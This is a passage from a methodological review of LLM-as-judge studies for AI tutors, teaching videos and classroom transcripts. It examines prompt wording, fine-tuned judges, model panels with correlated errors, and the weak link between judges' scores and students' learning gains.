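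Other results are mixed. *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores with those of 11 experts for AI tutors guiding a simulated student through a problem. Requiring an analysis before the score brought GPT-4.1's average about one point closer to the experts' on a five-point scale, but made little difference to the other LLM judges. Setting the temperature to 0, another common recommendation, moved GPT-4.1's average about 0.6 points further from the experts' and Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost one point further.

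### Examples of scored replies

Liu and colleagues also gave the judges example replies that experts had already scored. This reduced the average gap between the judges' scores and the experts' by about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 (both 2025), but experts had to write and score the examples.

The measure is the gap between average scores. Examples show a judge how strict to be, so they could close that gap without making the judge better at telling good tutoring from bad.

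The effect of examples also depends on the judge. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) studied essay scoring with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024. On one set of argumentative essays, cutting the examples from more than ten to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (Kendall's tau) from 0.44 to 0.39, but Llama's only from 0.576 to 0.571.

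In one test, adding three examples and extra context to prompts that had neither raised GPT-4o's agreement by 0.05 to 0.11 across five qualities, such as ideas and organisation. Llama's agreement stayed the same on one quality and fell slightly on the other four. A prompt improved for one model may need retesting before it is used with another.

### Technical terms or plain words

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct test of professional language. Its dataset has 273 science lessons scored on 13 EQuIP criteria, or 3,549 scores. The lessons average about 5,900 words, and the judge must give a score from 0 to 3 and quote evidence with page numbers.

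The researchers worked with specialists in science education to design three prompts. The few-shot prompt was the most detailed, with terms such as "crosscutting concepts" (ideas like cause and effect that apply across the sciences) and several scored examples. The zero-shot prompt was similar but had no examples. The simplified prompt left out the professional terms and examples, and consisted mainly of strict rules about quoting and output format.

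The study tested the prompts on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen3-4B-Instruct (2025). "Evidence match" is the share of the judge's evidence that is close in meaning to the human coders' evidence. The last row is an estimate for a judge that always gives a 0, the most common score in the dataset.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Average recall | Macro-F1 | Weighted kappa | Evidence match |
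|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, few-shot | 33.3% | 24.2% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 12.2% |
| Llama, zero-shot | 33.3% | 24.2% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 15.0% |
| Llama, simplified | 43.8% | 26.1% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 17.3% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 35.7% | 28.8% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 37.6% |
| Qwen, zero-shot | 33.9% | 27.8% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 35.0% |
| Qwen, simplified | 38.9% | 31.6% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 36.0% |
| Always 0 | 42% | 25% | 0.15 | 0 | – |

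Li, He and colleagues conclude that the simplified prompt was best. For Qwen this is fair, since it had the highest figures on every measure of scoring. For Llama it had the highest accuracy but the lowest macro-F1 and kappa. An average recall of 26%, when a constant guess gets 25%, suggests that Llama was giving nearly every lesson the same score. (Llama's first two rows are also identical on three measures but not on kappa. That would be a strange coincidence, so there may be a copying error.)

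Even Qwen's result doesn't show that plain words are better, because the simplified prompt was also shorter, had no examples and had stricter formatting rules. All the examples in the few-shot prompt were of lessons that scored 2 or 3, although about 42% of the correct scores were 0. To test the effect of plain words, researchers would need two prompts that differed only in vocabulary.

No prompt made either model a good judge, possibly in part because the models weren't given the human coders' scoring rules. The coders worked from official reviews of whole units, and a 0 usually meant that they couldn't trace any evidence for the criterion to that lesson. At first the coders agreed little with each other (kappa 0.23). After two meetings to agree on rules for doubtful cases, they scored the same 29 lessons again and reached 0.72. The published outlines of the three prompts don't include those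 rules. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers also tested with the simplified prompt, hardly ever gave a 0 or a 1.

### One dimension per call

Scoring each dimension in a separate call can weaken the halo effect, as Sunkavalli found with essays, but it may improve agreement with people only slightly. On the argumentative essays, Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls raised Kendall's tau by an average of about 0.01 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Llama.

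Separate calls are probably still worth making if a teacher will see the individual scores. They are harder to justify if the only aim is to rank tutors by their total.

### The range and direction of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 general items on three scales. Agreement between people and models was highest on the scale of 0 to 5, lower on 0 to 100, and lowest on 0 to 10. Both groups could give fractional scores, so the difference came from the range rather than the number of available scores.

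This result is a weak reason to prefer a 0 to 5 scale for teaching, because the best range varied between benchmarks and none was about teaching. It is more useful as a warning about comparing studies that use different scales. On open-ended tasks, the same model's scores often didn't match across scales, even after the researchers converted them to a common range.

It can also matter which answer counts as good, and a mix-up over this probably explains Maurya and colleagues' negative correlations. Some criteria in *L2-Bench* are easy to read backwards. One says that the response is "not appropriate" for the available resources, so a verdict of "true" counts against the response. In the repeatability test, Edgell and colleagues examined 101 cases in which a judge changed its verdict and attributed 11 to confusion over negatives like this. The largest group, 41 cases, were borderline decisions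 that better wording might not fix.

### Rewriting a prompt for guidance

The two prompts below are illustrations for the dimension "providing guidance". They use the student who was asked for 5 times 6 and answered 50. This is the weak version:

> You are an expert in pedagogy. Rate the tutor's reply from 1 to 10 for scaffolding, clarity, tone and accuracy.

This is an improved version, to which the conversation and the tutor's reply would be added:

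> Decide whether the tutor's reply gives the student useful help with this mistake. Don't judge its tone or style.
>
> The correct answer is 30. A good reply would help the student see that 50 is too big, perhaps by comparing 5 × 6 with 5 × 10, without giving the answer. Other approaches can be just as good.
>
> - **Yes:** the help is correct, fits the mistake and leaves the student something to work out.
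> - **To some extent:** the help is correct but vague or incomplete.
> - **No:** the reply gives no help, wrong help or just the answer. A question doesn't count as help if the tutor has already answered it.
>
> Examples for a student who says that 7 × 8 is 54:
>
> - **Yes:** "You know 7 × 7 is 49. What happens if you add another 7?"
> - **To some extent:** "Check your times tables."
> - **No:** "It's 56."
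>
> Reply with the label only.

The evidence for these changes varies in strength.

| Change | Finding behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer and a description of a good reply | Correlation rose from 0.625 to 0.725 in *MMTutorBench*, and kappa by about 0.05 in *L2-Bench* | Good |
| A rule about questions the tutor has already answered | The *EduFair-Bench* judge gave credit for such a question | Limited, since its prompt already had this rule for guidance |
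| One example for each label | Examples brought two judges' averages closer to experts' in *ELMES+* | Mixed |
| One dimension | Less halo, and slightly better agreement on essays | Modest |
| Named labels instead of 1 to 10 | 0 to 10 did worst in the test of scales, and numbers are easy to reverse | Indirect |
| "Useful help" instead of "scaffolding" | Qwen's result in *SciEval* | Weak |
| A label without a critique | Higher kappa in *L2-Bench*, but GPT-4.1 did better with reasoning in *ELMES+* | Mixed |

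The improved prompt also changes the meaning of a label. Wrong help counted as "To some extent" in Maurya and colleagues' rubric, but it counts as "No" under the improved prompt. Anyone comparing this judge with people would need human labels based on the new definition.

### Testing a prompt on the replies used to write it

Lane and Kageler first tried small models as judges for *CSTutorBench*, a July 2026 benchmark for programming tutors, but had to switch judges. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, gave one tutor's replies 91% to 96% of the available points, while a human rater gave them 61%.

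They switched to Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and wrote four versions of its instructions and rubric. The judge scored one criterion per call and received notes with the correct diagnosis of the student's bug. It was unreliable at counting sentences, so a script scored conciseness by counting characters. With the final version, the judge's overall scores differed from the human-reviewed scores by 0 to 7 percentage points for three of the four tutors, and by more for the fourth, DeepSeek-R1 8B.

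It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the revisions, because Lane and Kageler also changed the model and don't report how far off Sonnet's first version was. Errors can also cancel each other out, so that they don't show in the overall scores. Even with fixed instructions, accuracy sometimes affected the judge's score for actionability and sometimes didn't, so a person reviewed every score.

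Another problem is that the benchmark has only 17 questions, and the researchers seem to have used the same ones to revise the judge and to check it. This risks overfitting, where a prompt fits the peculiarities of the items used to develop it and does worse on new ones.

Overfitting can happen even without bad judgement. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on 40 tutor replies, and each prompt has a long-run accuracy of 70%. With 40 replies, luck typically moves a prompt's measured accuracy by about seven points in either direction. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 81% on average, and the researcher would report an 11-point improvement that doesn't exist. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the false gain would be smaller.

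Rewriting a prompt by hand can be worse than choosing one from a fixed list. For example, if the judge wrongly approves a reply about missing loops, the researcher may add a rule about missing loops. The judge then gets that reply right, but the rule may leave other mistakes unfixed or cause new ones.

Lane and Kageler revised the prompt for the tutors, which raised the scores of 10 of their 11 tutors, by an average of 11 points. But they wrote the revision in response to weaknesses on the same 17 questions, and they warn that some of the gain may be overfitting.

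Milder versions of the problem are common. Li, He and colleagues seem to have chosen their simplified prompt on the same test lessons they used to compare models, since the figures for Llama and Qwen are the same in the prompt comparison and the model comparison. They had only three prompts to choose from, so this can't have inflated the results much. Edgell and colleagues tried nine combinations of model and prompt on 48 tasks, picked one as their judge, and reported its results on those same tasks.

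Changing the prompt can still bring a real improvement. In the study of forum answers, automatic prompt optimisation nearly doubled GPT-4o's F1 for metacognition on test answers kept separate from those used to optimise the prompt. The human coders in *SciEval* were also tested on separate material. Their agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.72 on lessons they had already discussed, so the gain could have been partly memory, but they reached a kappa of 0.86 when they later scored 24 other lessons independently.

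## Do trained judges or panels of models do better?

Besides rewriting prompts, researchers have tried fine-tuning small models on human labels, combining several judgements of the same item, and dividing a rubric among several model calls with different jobs. Fine-tuning has brought the clearest gains, although nearly all the evidence comes from tests on new examples from the dataset used for fine-tuning. Panels gain much less than their size suggests because models tend to make the same mistakes.

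### Training on human labels

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce the labels people gave. Most of the studies below used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

*GRADE* (Bhalerao et al., May 2026) tested 120 combinations of model, training method and data on the BEA shared task's labelled replies. Each dimension had about 2,000 replies for training and 500 for testing. The five open models were Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024), and Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B (all 2025). The table shows macro-F1 for two of them and for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), which a shared-task team had prompted with examples.

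| Judge | Mistake identification | Mistake location | Guidance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning helped Qwen3-14B a lot on actionability but hardly at all on locating the mistake. This fits the idea that training mainly teaches a judge the annotators' conventions. What counts as a clear next step is partly a convention, but a judge has to follow the student's maths to locate a mistake, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does that better without fine-tuning.

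Training a separate judge for each dimension usually worked better than training one judge for all four. When Gemma 3 12B labeled every dimension at once, its score fell from 0.75 to 0.59 for mistake identification and from 0.69 to 0.57 for actionability.

Qwen3-14B has an optional reasoning mode. Turning it on after fine-tuning cut the model's score for mistake identification from 0.72 to 0.22, because it started solving the maths problems instead of giving labels. The drop came from a clash between the training format and the reasoning mode, so it isn't evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse. Before fine-tuning, the same mode lowered the score only to 0.52 and made little difference on the other dimensions.

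### Extra examples written by a model

Only a minority of the human labels are "No" or "To some extent", so Bhalerao and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write 1,000 more replies per dimension to fit those two labels. This fixed the training of Gemma 3 27B, which had failed on two dimensions. Its score for mistake identification rose from 0.30 to as much as 0.77, the best in the study. Models that already did well after training on the human labels improved little or got slightly worse.

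The researchers also had Qwen3-14B check its own examples and discard any that didn't seem to fit their labels. This roughly doubled the carbon emissions from producing the data but brought no consistent benefit. A model that misapplies a label when writing an example may well make the same mistake when checking it.

Synthetic examples seem to be riskiest for actionability. Gemma 3 12B's score on actionability fell from 0.69 to 0.58 with unchecked examples. When Al Hannan and colleagues added replies that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled, their judge's macro-F1 rose by 6 to 12 points on the other three dimensions but fell by 3 points on actionability. If actionability depends heavily on the annotators' conventions, examples that a model writes or labels by different criteria could easily pull the judge away from those conventions.

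### Does the training carry over?

*GRADE* doesn't show that its gains carry over to new data. The test replies came from the same collection of maths dialogues and the same tutors as the training replies. The paper doesn't report whether all the replies to a given dialogue were kept together in either the training set or the test set. If not, the judge's training data already included many of the test students' mistakes.

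The 0.77 should also be treated with some caution, because it isn't strictly comparable with the shared task's winning score of 0.72. The data for mistake identification came from a pool that included about 200 synthetic replies from an earlier study, and some of these may have ended up in the test set.

Other studies suggest that fine-tuned judges may be less reliable when they assess unfamiliar models or tutors. The fine-tuned judges of forum answers became much less accurate when different models wrote the answers, and the small fine-tuned judge in *AITutor-EvalKit* often disagreed with GPT-5 about unfamiliar tutors.

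A very high score can also mean that the labels were easy to learn. In *EduEVAL-DB*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 explain 139 school questions while playing different teachers, such as one who is confident but inaccurate and one who leaves things out. People helped write 20 explanations for a sarcastic teacher character. Judges then checked each of the 715 explanations for five risks. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, with a judge that always answers "no risk" for comparison.

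| Risk | Always "no risk" | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 19.4 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 4.8 |
| Irrelevant material | 19.4 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| Lack of depth | 19.4 | 32.0 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| Wrong level for the student | 19.4 | 5.4 | 22.0 | 0.3 |
| Ideological bias | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

The fine-tuned Llama made fewer errors than Gemini on everything except facts. But the labels depended on which teacher character gave the explanation, so every explanation by the "incomplete" teacher was labelled as lacking depth and no others were. A judge could therefore do very well by learning to recognise the characters, and an error rate of 0.3% suggests that at least one was easy to recognise. Two expert teachers checked only about 30% of the dataset.

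Gemini's 32% for depth may not be as bad as it looks. Nearly all the explanations were under 400 characters, and a reasonable reader might find many of them shallow, whoever wrote them.

### Trained judges for whole lessons

Training models to judge classroom lessons has had mixed results. The best of the eight small models that Bueno and colleagues fine-tuned did only as well on quality of feedback as guessing the same score every time. But *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) reports correlations with expert ratings above 0.65 for models built to read transcripts sentence by sentence, which was higher than the average correlation between human raters.

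*Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) also compares trained models with people. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Aspect of the lesson | Human raters | Model trained on text | Model trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of discourse (such as how far the teacher directs it) | 0.507 | 0.364 | 0.465 |
| Questioning | 0.228 | 0.387 | 0.163 |
| Explanations | 0.241 | 0.317 | 0.153 |

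The text model did better than the human raters on questioning and explanations, but the raters agreed so little on these that they were easy to beat. The audio model did better than the text model on the nature of the discourse, where the raters agreed most. Training on transcripts may not make up for the evidence that transcripts leave out.

Training works better when the task is to label single sentences. In *CantoTalk*, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B sorted Cantonese maths teachers' utterances into ten types of talk with a macro-F1 of 0.77. But knowing the types of sentences a teacher uses may not help much in judging the quality of the lesson, as Wang, Hankour and colleagues found with a similar classifier.

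### What nine votes are worth

Suppose nine judges each label a tutor's reply correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if at least five judges are right:

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. The sum is 0.90, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%.

If all nine judges are wrong about the same 30% of replies, their vote is always unanimous, and it is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge's.

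Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose 20% of the replies contain a question that teaches nothing, and every judge gives credit for it. On the other replies, each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each judge is again right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right on nearly all of the other replies and none of the misleading ones, or about 80% in total. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 80%.

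Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task unrelated to teaching. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had labelled. On average, each model was right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

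The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. With the same φ, even an endless supply of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But researchers need human labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel at least protects against picking the worst one.

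Models seem to share mistakes about teaching too. Hardy and Kim found that lesson ratings from 16 models were more closely related to one another than to experts' ratings. Combining models made their scores align even less with student learning.

### One judge out of five, asked nine times

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) chose its judge by testing five candidates against human labels. Three experts with advanced degrees in computer science or education technology scored 300 responses from AI models. A third of the responses answered teaching tasks, such as explaining a concept or planning a lesson, a third replied to harmful requests that a teacher should redirect, and a third were materials such as feedback on students' work. The table shows each candidate's weighted kappa with the experts' final scores.

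| Judge | Teaching tasks | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.836 | 0.825 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.812 | 0.798 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
| Llama 4 | 0.761 | 0.751 |
| One expert with another | 0.862 | 0.856 |

Qwen3.6 came first on all three kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it agrees with the experts about as closely as they agree with one another. Their comparison slightly favors the model, because they compared it with the median of three experts but compared each expert with only one other. By the usual formula for averaging raters, a fourth expert's agreement with the other three would have been about 0.90. The researchers also chose responses from across the score range, which tends to raise agreement.

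For the benchmark itself, they took the majority verdict from nine calls to Qwen3.6. Their reported average of 0.83 seems to come from single calls, and they don't say how much voting added. Voting across calls to one model can only remove the variation between its runs. In *L2-Bench*, 98% of verdicts stayed the same on repeated runs with the better prompt, so voting could change very few of them.

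In another part of *ELBench*, ten models answered 500 multiple-choice questions about classroom situations, each with one answer that experts preferred. All ten chose the same wrong option on 53 questions, which shows how far models can share a view of teaching. One of these questions asked which reply best teaches responsibility after a child is bullied. The experts preferred telling the classmates that standing by is itself wrong, but every model chose a gentler prompt to consider other people's perspectives.

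Jiang and colleagues found that models often preferred the gentler, more Socratic or more elaborate option over the one that served the stated goal. Some teachers might agree with the models about the bullying case. But if the experts are right, a panel of these ten models would unanimously choose the wrong answer, and their agreement would look like strong evidence for it.

### Three agents watch a teaching video

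An agent here is a model call, or series of calls, with its own instructions and inputs. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, used three agents to score teaching videos, all running on Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Content analyst:** watches the video, writes a timestamped outline and lists possible errors.
- **Objective scorer:** reads that report, without seeing the video, and scores factual accuracy and coverage of the topic.
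- **Simulated student:** watches the video in the role of a particular learner and scores the other eight dimensions, such as vocabulary, pacing and visual design.

For a video on cell division, the learner is a seventh-grader who can focus for 15 minutes and knows that living things are made of cells, but doesn't know the vocabulary for chromosomes. The 1-to-5 scores therefore measure how well the video suits that student.

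The test of EduPanel used 12 videos, three on each of four topics. Twelve experts in Taiwan with degrees and teaching experience scored each video on ten dimensions. EduPanel's scores differed from the experts' consensus by an average of 0.85 points, compared with 0.87 for the median expert.

That is a weak standard because the experts disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38) and averaging 12 people's scores pulls the consensus towards the middle. Giving every video the same average score on every criterion would have been off by only about 0.7 points, an estimate based on the published agreement and spread. Experts and models that use the whole scale therefore look inaccurate by this measure.

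The choice of dimensions also limits the result. The researchers first tried a rubric with 24 dimensions on ten strong videos. The judge gave nearly all of these videos top marks on some dimensions, averaging 4.9 for logical structure and 4.8 for scaffolding, so the researchers dropped those dimensions. This makes sense for measuring agreement, but because the experts never scored the dropped dimensions, we can't tell whether the videos were that good or the judge was lenient. Only about five of the 14 dropped dimensions scored near the top of the scale, and the researchers don't explain why they dropped the others.

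### Did dividing the work help?

Dong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and compared each version's scores with a set of reference scores. One researcher had chosen the reference scores after reading the experts' scores and discussion, as well as the AI's comments. The reference scores had a standard deviation of 1.22.

| Version | Average error | Correlation | Standard deviation of its scores |
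|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| One call does everything | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| No content analyst | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| Neutral learner | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Transcript only | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Dividing the work among three agents didn't reduce the average error. The single call bunched its scores together and never gave a 5, while the three agents spread theirs slightly too widely. The agents were better at judging fit to the learner, with an error of 0.42 against 0.61, but they were more lenient, scoring 0.37 points too high on average against 0.04 for the single call. Seeing the video and having a description of the learner mattered much more than dividing the work, and a single call can be given both.

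The reference scores may also favour EduPanel, because the researcher had read its comments. When Dong and colleagues replaced Gemini with a GPT model, the average error against these scores rose from 0.55 to 1.00. The error against the experts' consensus, which involved no AI, barely changed (from 0.85 to 0.87). Gemini's comments may have persuaded the researcher because they identified real errors, but the 0.55 doesn't come from an independent test.

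The simulated student's scores change with the description of the learner, perhaps too much. On 32 other videos, changing the learner from a middle-school pupil to a first-year university student raised its vocabulary scores by 1.43 points, compared with 0.57 for non-expert human raters.

### Experts with the judge's help

The same 12 experts then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons and could revise their own. On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

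The study had no control group that simply scored the videos again, so some of the improvement may come from practice. When the reference scores are based only on the experts' own first scores, the gain shrinks from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50, but agreement would rise whenever people move towards the same suggested score, even if that score is wrong.

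EduPanel found at least one clear mistake that all 12 experts missed. A biology video said that DNA is copied during prophase I, the first stage of meiosis, but cells copy it before meiosis begins.

To see whether experts would notice the judge's mistakes, the researchers replaced some of its scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could check from the video. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score. If you pick one planted error and one correct score at random, the experts' rating is higher for the correct score about 77% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.77).

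An AUC of 0.77 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but AUC doesn't measure the share of errors that experts caught. They disagreed with the planted scores only 44% of the time, even though the researchers had told them the assistant could be wrong. When the planted score was off by four points, the widest gap the scale allows, they still missed it 45% of the time.

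## Does a judge that agrees with experts recognise teaching that helps students learn?

Most tests of LLM judges treat the expert's score as the right answer. But schools want teaching that helps students learn, and an expert's score is only a guide to that. A judge's score can therefore fail either because it differs from the score an expert would give or because the expert's score has little to do with learning.

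An LLM judge often disagrees with experts because it lacks the video or misapplies the rubric. But even an expert who applies the rubric perfectly can fail to recognise teaching that helps students learn. The rubric may reward a practice that looks good but does little for students, and an observer sees only a few minutes of a whole year. Teachers also adapt to their classes. If pupils make many mistakes, their teacher has more chances to show skill in correcting them, so a high score for handling errors may partly reflect a struggling class.

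A judge can agree well with experts and still be useless for predicting learning. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts', and the experts' have a correlation of 0.18 with learning, which is about what earlier research found for CLASS. If the judge's departures from the experts had nothing to do with learning, its own correlation with learning would be 0.6 × 0.18, or about 0.11. But they may be related to learning, in either direction. With r₁ and r₂ for the two known correlations, the third can be anywhere in the range

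r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

which here runs from −0.68 to 0.89. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.9 with the experts could have one of −0.27 with learning. The only way to find out is to compare the judge with learning directly.

### How value-added measures work

The usual measure of a teacher's effect on learning is value-added. Statisticians predict each student's end-of-year test score from earlier scores and from the characteristics of the student, class and school. The teacher's value-added is roughly the average amount by which students' actual scores differ from their predicted scores. If a class is predicted to average 50 and averages 53, the teacher's value-added is roughly +3 points.

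Value-added estimates are noisy. A class is a small sample, students have bad days, and the prediction can miss things that affect a class. Hardy and Kim compare their accuracy to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's results from the previous season. Relating the estimates to 15 minutes of one lesson is even harder. Value-added also measures only what the test covers, so a teacher who gets pupils to enjoy maths may get no credit for it.

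Hardy and Kim used both value-added measures in the NCTE data, one from state tests and one from a low-stakes test that the project ran. To allow for measurement error, they divided each alignment figure by the square root of the agreement between the two measures. If that agreement were 0.25, every figure would double. The adjustment moves each figure further from zero but can't change its sign.

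### Sixteen models and two targets

Hardy and Kim's March 2026 study is the most direct test of whether general-purpose LLM judges recognise teaching that raises achievement. They had 16 models score segments of the NCTE maths lessons. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, and LearnLM, a Google model designed for education.

Each model used Wang and Demszky's three prompts and seven rating tasks. Three tasks came from CLASS (positive climate, behaviour management and instructional dialogue) and four from MQI (explanations, handling of student errors, students' own reasoning and imprecise mathematical language). The models produced 103,148 scores.

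Hardy and Kim used four of the seven tasks for the main comparison, to cover different aspects of teaching: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, handling of errors, and imprecise language. They reversed the scale for imprecise language so that a higher score was always better.

They used Kendall's tau to compare each model's scores with the experts' ratings and with the teacher's value-added for that year. Here is an invented example with three lessons.

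| Lesson | Expert's score | Model's score | Teacher's value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 0.05 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −0.08 |

Three lessons, A, B and C, make three pairs. The model and the expert both rank A above B and C, but they disagree about the order of B and C. With two agreements, one disagreement and no ties, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

The expert's ranking also has a tau of 0.33 with value-added, because the two differ only in the order of A and B. But the model's ranking matches value-added only in the order of A and C, so its tau is −0.33. The model therefore does worse than chance at recognising effective teaching, even though it agrees with an expert who has some ability to recognise it.

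### Closer to the experts, no closer to learning

The models' scores were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Hardy and Kim measured this with distance correlation, which detects any kind of relationship between two sets of scores, not just a linear one. Each model's scores on different tasks were also more closely related than the experts' were. The models' scores seem to reflect a general impression of good teaching, while the experts distinguished its parts.

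Models that agreed more with experts were no better at identifying the teachers whose students gained most, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to learning. For handling of errors, the typical rank correlation (tau) with value-added was about −0.15. With no ties and no adjustment for noise, that would mean ordering 42.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

A few smaller or older models aligned slightly better with learning but worse with experts. Hardy and Kim read these models' output and found that the models often weren't applying the rubric. They may have picked up on superficial features of the transcripts that happened to go with higher gains in this sample.

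DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than DeepSeek-V3.1 on either target. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also made no clear difference.

Hardy and Kim also tried two ways of combining models. One gave more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge. On handling of errors, this moved the median tau with learning from about −0.15 to −0.28. The other kept only the segments on which all the models in a group gave the same score, and on behaviour management this produced values below −0.2. (The second method also changes which lessons are in the comparison, so some of its effect could come from the selection.)

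Like any panel, these combinations could remove only the errors that differed between models. If the models also all tend to favour teaching that helps students learn less, removing the other errors makes that tendency clearer.

Hardy and Kim suspect that the models respond to features such as fluency, emotional tone and signs of participation. The result for behaviour management may have another explanation, which nobody seems to have tested. In a well-behaved class the teacher rarely has to mention behaviour, so the transcript contains little evidence of it. A judge that gives credit for clear reminders and calm corrections would therefore give higher scores to classes that need them.

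### How much depends on the model and the prompt?

Hardy and Kim next examined where the errors came from. They used generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. For each score they calculated

error = (model's standardised score − teacher's value-added)²

They then estimated how much of the variation in this error was associated with the model, the prompt, the rating task, the transcript, and combinations of these. A combination matters if, for example, one model makes unusually large errors on one transcript for one task but not elsewhere.

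| Source of variation in the error | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating task | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| Model | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Prompt | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 |
| Transcript | 0.02 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Model and prompt together | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Task and transcript together | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Model, task and transcript together | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Model, prompt and transcript together | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
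| Remainder, including noise | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.29 |

The six combinations missing from the table each have a share of 0.03 or less.

Hardy and Kim conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the variation. That figure seems to be the sum of the shares for the model, the prompt, their combination, and each of them combined with the task. The larger shares all involve the particular transcript. This suggests that a new prompt may help with one lesson and hurt with another, so trying more prompts is unlikely to improve results reliably.

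The intervals are too wide to support so firm a conclusion about prompts. The prompt's share of the variation could be anything from zero to 0.58, which is more than half. Hardy and Kim take the long upper tail as a sign that some prompts occasionally cause large errors. A simpler explanation is that three prompts are too few to show how much prompts matter in general. The interval for the rating task is just as wide, probably because there were only four tasks.

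A different model or prompt could also change more than 15% of the variation. An upper limit would include every term that involves either one, which comes to about 58%, or 80% with the remainder included (using the published means instead of the medians in the table). Hardy and Kim report a ceiling of this kind, 56.4%, for a version of the analysis that covers all seven tasks and keeps the direction of each error. They consider it optimistic because nobody knows in advance which model and prompt will suit a given transcript. That is reasonable, but reporting only the 15% gives a very different impression from reporting the ceiling as well.

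A small share for the model means only that these 16 models had similar errors on average. It doesn't limit how well a better model could do.

The transcript's share of the variation, 2%, is also suspiciously small. A teacher's value-added is the same whichever model does the scoring, so a lesson by an exceptional teacher should produce large errors for nearly every model. If value-added and the models' scores were unrelated and varied by the same amount, the transcript alone should account for about a quarter of the variation. Its share is probably smaller because value-added varied much less than the scores did, in which case the "error" mostly reflects how extreme each model's scores were. The table would then be better evidence that the models were inconsistent than that they failed to recognise learning.

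The analysis that keeps the direction of errors is more useful here, because it shows how often models were wrong in the same way. The share for task and transcript together rises from 0.04 to 0.12. Generalizability theory can then estimate how reliably an average over many models and prompts would reveal this shared error. With 16 models and three prompts it is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.20/16 + 0.02/3 + 0.17/48) = 0.84

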